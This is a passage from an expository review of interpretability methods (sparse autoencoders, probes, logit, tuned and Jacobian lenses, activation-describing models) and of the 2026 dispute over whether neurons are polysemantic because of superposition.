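Even if the activations are sums of a few fixed directions, the latents will match the network's features only if the network uses the sum with the lowest penalty. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a penalty of this kind can recover the true directions when the data were generated from such sums. But when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated such data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four current designs they tried found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

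Some latents look very clean. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the tokens that activate one latent across its full range of activation strengths, and found mostly apostrophes, with other punctuation at the weak end. This is a much better check than a list of the top ten examples. The label "apostrophes" would still be too broad, since other latents respond to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Even if a latent looks clean, training an autoencoder gives no evidence that the network uses it, because neither term of the loss depends on what the network does with the activations afterwards.

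### Labels written by a language model

The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real language models had 73,728 and 131,072 latents, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers often have another language model label latents, using a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. The labelling model reads samples of text on which a latent is active and writes a short description. A model then reads only the description and predicts how active the latent will be on other text. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

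Cunningham and colleagues list the results for the first five latents in one layer of a small model, which is a fairer sample than hand-picked examples. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" sounds just as definite but scored 0.19, so it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in that latent's activation. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. Someone who saw the labels without the scores could not tell which ones predicted activation well.

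The procedure assumes that a short description of the input can capture what a latent responds to. Scores fell towards the model's final layers, and Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder or the labelling caused the drop. Late latents are often easiest to explain by their effect on the next word, which the labelling model was not shown. The labelling model also sometimes missed patterns that depended on the previous or next word. High scores are also hard to interpret, because on a related test, autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues had tied to random values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones.

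### Probes

A probe needs more from the researcher than an autoencoder does, because she has to choose the property and supply labelled examples. A linear probe for a set of categories computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the predictions fit the labels. A nonlinear probe puts a layer of neurons in between, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.

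A probe with enough parameters can memorise its examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers train a second probe of the same kind on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. They call the difference selectivity, and Barez and colleagues recommend the check as a standard. Suppose one probe reaches 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on random ones, while a simpler probe reaches 93 and 60. The simpler probe is less accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is 33 points instead of 5, so its result is better evidence that the activations encode the property in an accessible form.

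Selectivity doesn't help with the more basic choice of which categories to probe for. A probe can only sort activations into the categories the researcher gives it, and the network may use different ones.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "A4", and learned to continue them without being given the rules or shown a board.

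The network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the performance. Perhaps the network keeps track of the board.

The researchers trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20 per cent on the trained network, only a little better than the 27 to 29 per cent they got on an untrained one. A nonlinear probe got down to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the network represents the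 board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same trained network and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Their lowest error rates were:

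| Probe | Labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 0.4% |

The labels matter because a linear probe can add multiples of two variables but can't multiply the variables together. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black if *m* × *t* is +1 and white if it is −1. If the network stores *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can do little better than chance at identifying the colour of each disc. About 47 per cent of squares are occupied, so a probe that finds every empty square but gets half the discs wrong has an error rate of 23.5 per cent. The best linear probes in the two papers had error rates of 20 and 25 per cent.

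A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication with just two neurons, because

$$m \times t = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1$$

for all four combinations of +1 and −1. So the nonlinear probe's success doesn't show that the network works out which discs are black. The probe may have worked that out from things the network does represent.

The choice of labels determined whether the network counted for or against the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Othello was a counterexample when the labels were "black" and "white", but the same network became one of the better pieces of evidence for the hypothesis when they were "mine" and "theirs". The presence of information about the board was not in question, because the nonlinear probe had already found it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which supports the claim of a learned board with a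 different method, describes the earlier finding as linear probes working "if trained slightly differently". This understates the change, since the new labels reversed the conclusion about the hypothesis.

Changing the labels until a linear probe works would be a serious problem if the new labels were contrived, because nothing could then count against linear features. But the labels "mine" and "theirs" have a basis in the rules of Othello, which are the same for both colours, so a player can work out the legal moves by knowing only which discs are hers and which are her opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this argument for the same change of labels and reports 99.5 per cent accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also found a pattern that the probes did not produce. Some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, alternating at each turn, as one would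 expect if the network works with "mine" and "theirs".

Edits guided by the nonlinear black-and-white probe changed the network's moves almost as successfully as edits along the new directions, so intervening on the activations did not show which vocabulary was better. The average number of errors per position was 0.12 with the probe's edits, 0.10 with the new directions and 2.72 without any edit. An accurate probe also does not show that the network always relies on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty.

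Their paper reports an error rate of 63 to 66 per cent for a linear probe on an untrained network, which is worse than always answering "empty". The earlier paper's figure of 27 to 29 per cent is the safer comparison, and it makes the trained network's advantage look smaller.

A linear probe for deception could fail for the same reason the first Othello probes did. Its labels might mark whether a statement is false, while the model represents whether the statement agrees with the user's beliefs.

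### Three lenses

Researchers use a lens to turn middle-layer activations into words without choosing a property first. It multiplies the activations by a fixed table of numbers and returns a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The final layer of a language model already has such a table, the unembedding $W_U$, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. The three best-known lenses use it differently:

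$$\text{Logit lens: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

$$\text{Tuned lens: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

$$\text{Jacobian lens: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step.

The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist in 2020, skips the layers after the one being examined and outputs what the model would predict if they added nothing. This output is meaningful only if the middle layers represent words along the same directions as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that they often don't. In two of the models they examined, the lens's top word at more than half the layers was often the word the model had just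 read. The lens also favours some words regardless of the text. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. By comparison, the final predictions of a small model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct this. For each layer, they trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. This greatly reduced the bias. They also argue that because the lens is trained on the model's own predictions instead of a researcher's labels, training does not reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned.

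That is true of the model as a whole, but not of the layer being read. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a middle layer might hold "Texas" and "capital" before the model has retrieved "Austin". Training still rewards the tuned lens for producing "Austin" at that layer, because the model goes on to write it. When "Austin" appears, a reader can't tell whether the model already has the answer or the lens has predicted it from "Texas" and "capital". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports finding that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" like this and is less useful than the logit lens for studying intermediate steps.

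Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what activations do to the output. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number at the end of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier point. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers every position *t* in the text and every position *t′* from *t* onwards, so the lens picks up words that the activations make more likely immediately or later. If *J* left the activations unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, explains why the lens that uses *J* should be less prone than the tuned lens to picking up conclusions the model has yet to reach. The tuned lens draws on everything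 that usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including those conclusions. A tiny change to the activations is too small to set off the further processing that leads to them, so its effect reflects what is already there.

The averaging assumes that a direction has a similar effect across contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score for "seven" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens shows nothing, even though the direction changes the score in every context. The lens is also limited to concepts with their own token. As Barez and colleagues point out, a reader who sees "photo" can't tell whether the model represents photographs or the first piece of "photoperiodism". The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

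Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to argue that language models have a small workspace of concepts they can report on. In their measurements, a short list of lens directions never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. A word that appears in the lens may be informative, but if "deceive" does not appear, at least nine tenths of the variation is still unexplained.

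A revised version of the lens shows that even an instrument defined by a formula can depend on judgement. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values to the average. They group similar activations, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine these with weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. They also filter out spurious tokens. In their tests, the new lens shows the intermediate steps more reliably, and the filtering seems sensible. But somebody has to decide which readouts are poor and which tokens are spurious, and a strange token could reflect something real and unexpected about the model. Anyone who reports a result from such a lens should also report what the filter removed.

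### Language models that describe activations

A single word is a crude description of an activation, so researchers have tried using language models to describe activations in sentences. The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. The researcher gives a model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces its activations at the question mark with the ones she wants to read. The pattern makes the model more likely to name whatever the inserted activations encode. But the model wasn't trained on transplanted activations, and they can distort its output.

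LatentQA avoids this by training the describing model on activations paired with questions and answers. In one example, the prompt asks for a reply with "triumphant hubris", and the describing model learns to answer a question about the reply's style from the activations alone. But the right answers come from the prompt, so the describing model may learn to reconstruct the prompt and answer from that.

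*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with questions from earlier evaluations of such methods, such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama 3, the LatentQA method answered 64 per cent correctly on average and Patchscopes 38 per cent. Llama 3 also scored 64 per cent when given only the original text. The researchers then trained another model to recover the text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were about as good as LatentQA's on most tasks.

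A tie like this shows only that the questions were too easy to reveal whether the describing model used what was special about the activations, which is how Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues read it. Their last experiment is more damaging. They arranged for the describing model to have knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from its own knowledge. A developer who used such an instrument to find out what a model knows about a dangerous subject could instead learn what the describing model knows.

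Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, need no answer key for the main part of their training. One language model reads an activation and writes a description *z*. Another reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error small:

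$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where AR is the rebuilding model. The descriptions ended up carrying enough information to account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, they first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages the activations came from. The style of those summaries persisted through later training. The instrument's vocabulary therefore began as one model's way of summarising text, not as a record of another model's computation. The two models could also have developed a code that only they could read. The researchers found little sign of this, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the rebuilt activation only slightly worse.

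False details are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the instrument's output included the name of a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims about the text. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but they had no such check for claims about the model's reasoning.

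They therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means. This worked well in one case, where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt, but not the answer, into English. They searched the training data and found such examples, a finding that doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

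| Instrument | Built-in assumption | Typical artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | The texts cover the inputs that matter, and the strongest activations are typical | A name that fits only one dataset |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sums of a few fixed directions, and the cheapest sum is the one the network uses | One latent for two features that often occur together |
| Automated label | A short description of the input captures what the latent responds to | A definite-sounding label that predicts activations badly |
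| Probe | The researcher's categories match the network's | Failure because of the wrong labels, or success because the probe did the work itself |
| Logit lens | Middle layers represent words along the same directions as the last layer | The word the model has just read, or words the lens favours everywhere |
| Tuned lens | Whatever predicts the final output is already present in the layer | An answer that appears before the model has worked it out |
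| Jacobian lens | A concept has its own token and a similar effect in most contexts | Part of a longer word mistaken for a concept, or noise in early layers |
| Language model describing activations | The description comes from the activations, not from the input text or the describing model's own knowledge | Fluent but false details |

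## The same neurons read two ways: the superposition dispute

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the best-known evidence for this belief, which he had helped find. Both sides can record the same activations from the same neurons, but they disagree about what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common, and therefore about whether interpreting the neuron requires a second model.

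### The original reading

The evidence came from InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had traced curve detectors. It included the neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also included a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in neurons used for other things, and that later neurons could recover it.

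Four imaginary dog neurons, one per breed, show how such storage could work. A dog of the first breed produces the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and a car produces (2, 2, 2, 2). A later neuron adds the four activations, subtracts 6 and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 2 for the car and 0 for any single dog, so the four neurons have stored a fifth feature. The later neuron is occasionally wrong. Two dogs of different breeds produce (4, 4, 0, 0), and it again outputs 2, although there is no car.

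Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the usual argument for expecting superposition, which is that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons in small artificial networks. A year later, Bricken and colleagues cited the cat-and-car neuron to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study, and they trained dictionaries instead.

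Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. The median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

However, a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can respond to several things. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. For example, if a cat produces activations of (0.7, 0.7) in two neurons and a car produces (0.7, −0.7), the first neuron responds to both, but the two neurons store only two features, which don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues add that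 polysemantic neurons appear even in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

The capacity argument also has a gap, because neurons can work in combination. Seventy neurons, twenty for colours and fifty for objects, can represent 1,000 kinds of coloured object. The success of sparse autoencoders is not conclusive evidence of superposition either. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

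### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that develops tools for understanding and editing neural networks. He presents his essay as an informal working hypothesis. He now proposes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

This is a change in how someone sees the same responses, much like the ones Kuhn described, but it is easier to test because the network still exists. If the V is what matters, plain V shapes should activate the neuron, and cat faces and cars should stop activating it when someone paints over the V. The account should also explain the cat legs in the original description. Without such tests, the V could be an interpretation added after the fact, since a person who studies two sets of pictures long enough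 will usually find a shape common to both.

His argument about the car and the dogs is stronger. Cammarata writes that nothing in the network "reads that combination". In the imaginary example, this means that the later neuron that adds four activations and subtracts 6 does not exist. Without it, the dog neurons' weak responses to cars are not storage, and he attributes them to ordinary generalisation and composition. Anyone with the network's weights can check whether such a neuron exists. He also says he knows of no published second circuit of the right shape. That counts for less, because most researchers stopped studying individual neurons once they accepted superposition.

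Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training that develop from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata holds that such responses share a history researchers can trace, whereas on the superposition account a network groups features that don't interfere with one another, so researchers can infer almost nothing about one of a neuron's responses from another.

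Some apparent polysemanticity also came from the tool Cammarata's team was using. One neuron in a language model responds to the Titanic, and the automated tool listed several unrelated jobs for it. A closer look showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before each token. Cammarata reports that the "unrelated jobs" his team has examined in depth almost always turn out this way.

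The boat example is convincing, but it also shows a risk. If researchers look harder at a neuron only when it seems to have several functions, they will correct cases where a neuron was wrongly judged to have several functions but not cases where it was wrongly judged to have one. Millikan's treatment of the unwelcome oil drop had the same flaw. Researchers can avoid it by examining an equal number of neurons that seem to have one function just as closely.

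### The retrained image network

Besides reinterpreting old pictures, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He attributes this to architectural flaws that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the result look even worse. For the new version, he kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

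In his next experiment, Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against a reply that a defender of superposition could make, that the better architecture uses its neurons more efficiently and so has less need to pack features together. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been full of neurons like the one for cats and cars.

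These data are new and could have come out the other way. They are the best evidence in the essay, but they rest on Cammarata's judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable", which he made with a hypothesis in mind. The retrained network also cannot show what the neurons in the original network were doing. To investigate this, he retrained the original architecture, picked the least legible neurons he could find, and followed them through training. He saw them grow into "reasonable, adjacent territory". Whether territory is adjacent is also a matter of judgement. In addition, image classification may need far fewer features than language.

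### Where one job ends

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B multiply two weighted sums of their input *x*:

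$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. With a gate of 4, a second sum of 3 gives an activation of about 11.8, while −3 gives about −11.8. The neuron then adds its activation *a* times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so its two poles push the stream in opposite directions. A neuron that responds to chess at one pole and to rain at the other counts as two clean poles, but someone counting whole neurons could call it polysemantic.

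The 2023 figures measured other things. Bricken and colleagues rated whole neurons in a one-layer model against a rubric, and Bills and colleagues scored written explanations by how well they predicted activations. The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore does not measure how much cleaner models have become or how wrong the earlier researchers were.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. The Titanic neuron's weak activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. If researchers ignore these, the neuron responds only to the Titanic. If they include them, it responds to either several related things or a single broad one, depending on whether "the age of steamships" counts as one thing. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure shifts with the threshold, and says that for strong activations the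 share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent in the small samples he has studied closely. He doubts that much depends on what counts as "one thing" and cares more about why things share a neuron.

Other researchers have found the same dependence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate a model's MLP. Individual neurons were polysemantic over a broad range of activations, but their top activations could be as monosemantic as those of the transcoders. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a related problem about words with several meanings. Standard measures count a neuron as polysemantic if it responds to both river banks and financial banks, although it may only be detecting the word "bank" before the model has resolved its meaning. Most of the shared neurons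 it analyzed were of this kind, and only a small remainder looked like genuine superposition.

### The study from Goodfire

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, made the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They tested whether a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect, whether each neuron has few roles, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

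For the first test they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. This result makes ignoring weak activations less arbitrary, but it is little evidence about superposition, because a neuron that responded to unrelated things such as cats and cars would also be inactive most of the time. An average can also hide a serious failure. If the loss became ten times as large on one typical token in 10,000 and stayed the same everywhere else, the average would rise by only 0.09 per cent.

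inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure also leaves out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8. A person who wants to explain how a model chose one word cares about the number more than the share, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read through.

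For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, including one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

In this test, Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's "job" as what it does in the model's computation, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. The older studies defined the job by what those texts have in common. The newer definition is better for explaining behaviour. But a neuron can have one job by that definition and several by the older one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

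Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as baselines. This control is essential because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in random directions in BERT as often as in neurons. If random directions had equally few modes, the small number would come from the text or the grouping method, not the neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) made a similar comparison, with a clear result. It trained small networks on artificial data in 25 clusters and found neurons that specialised in one cluster. When the researchers randomised the directions of the neurons' weights, effectively none met the same standard, so chance could not explain the specialisation.

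For the last test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model that read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy task, since "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. In a harder test, the researchers replaced each neuron's activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence for the main part of a description, since a wrong one would be unlikely to lead to record activations, but it doesn't rule out a second function that the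 description omits.

### A neuron that adds "John"

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Dunlap is at Anthropic, and Shone did the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron adds the same thing to the residual stream, a push towards the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

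In at most about 1 per cent of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This bears more directly on superposition than the sparsity result does. A neuron's output is always the same apart from its sign and strength, so if a network had packed two unrelated concepts into that output, the neuron would add both whenever it was active. The finding depends on the Jacobian lens, which they used to read the outputs, so a second concept without its own token could go unnoticed.

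They also answered two other objections to studying neurons. One is that a model represents the same concept differently in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

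In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

The case for neurons also has support from outside Goodfire, and it predates Cammarata's essay. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but they reproduced the MLP's output less accurately and were worse at detecting very specific things, such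 as particular pairs of words. These results show that neurons are useful units to study, but they don't rule out superposition.

Superposition may also be present in one part of a model and absent from another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream could still have superposed features to separate. The older view still has defenders. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the position that each neuron's activation contributes to several features in a context-dependent way.

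### The critics and the company

Three well-known researchers played down the essay in comments that *Media Monitor* took from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" is a fair description of the V shape, but a less fair one of the retrained networks. Potts isn't hostile to the field, and had written about its sceptics a year earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025).

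Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Cammarata says that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. Both could be right, because a person can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledged that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

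Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Whether neurons or latents are the network's true units matters less to researchers who choose tools by how well they solve a practical problem.

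Goodfire has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire's financial interest doesn't obviously favour one side of this dispute. An earlier interview page, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, promoted Goodfire's "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". A company that sells interpretability benefits if customers believe that networks can be understood, by whatever method. That is a reason to discount the essay's optimism more than its choice of neurons over latents, and to give extra weight to tests by outsiders. inneratom-ai plans such a test of the 90 per cent figure.

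### Observations that would separate the readings

The superposition account predicts that some neurons recover a packed feature from a combination of unrelated neurons, like the imaginary neuron that recovers the car feature from dog neurons. Researchers could search the weights of many networks for such neurons and confirm each candidate by removing the combination and checking that the network loses the feature. A good number of confirmed cases would refute Cammarata's general claim. If a thorough search found none, that would be strong evidence against superposition in neurons.

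A test of recursive generalization has to guard against hindsight, because people are good at inventing links between things. Graders could be told a neuron's main job and asked to pick its secondary response from a list of ten, where the other nine come from other neurons. They should be right about a tenth of the time if networks group features arbitrarily, and much more often if secondary responses grow out of the main job. If recursive generalization is right, then even for pairs that look unrelated to the graders, saved copies of the model from earlier in training should contain the intermediate steps, as they did between "iy" and "do it yourself".

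The experiment with networks of different sizes would be more informative on language models, which have more to represent. Graders who didn't know each model's size would record whether neurons in the smaller models cover broader categories or unrelated things.

The choice of texts matters in all of these tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and strings known to make models behave oddly. Tests on ordinary text can miss a rare job. If one in a thousand of a neuron's strong activations belongs to a second job, someone who reads a hundred of them at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of poles have one main job could be accurate even if many of them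 also had a rare second job. A developer looking for behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions would need to find those second jobs.

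## Testing a method where the answer is known

Researchers who use an instrument to settle a dispute about a network's neurons or latents need a reason to think that the instrument works. The natural test is to check whether its results are correct, but they need a working instrument to find out which results are correct. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985).

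Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, a physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar that should vibrate as they pass. Weber reported about seven signals a day, far more than theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his own critics found fault with five of them. Physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell which detectors were good, but they had built the detectors to find that out. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they also judged each other's work by reputation, nationality and size of university. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten points out in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that this doesn't follow, because people who use unscientific criteria may have scientific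 ones as well.

Collins accepted that the regress does not arise for some instruments. Everyone agrees that a certain type of laser should vaporise concrete, so its builder can tell whether it works. A sparse autoencoder has no equally obvious sign of success.

### Calibration and its limit

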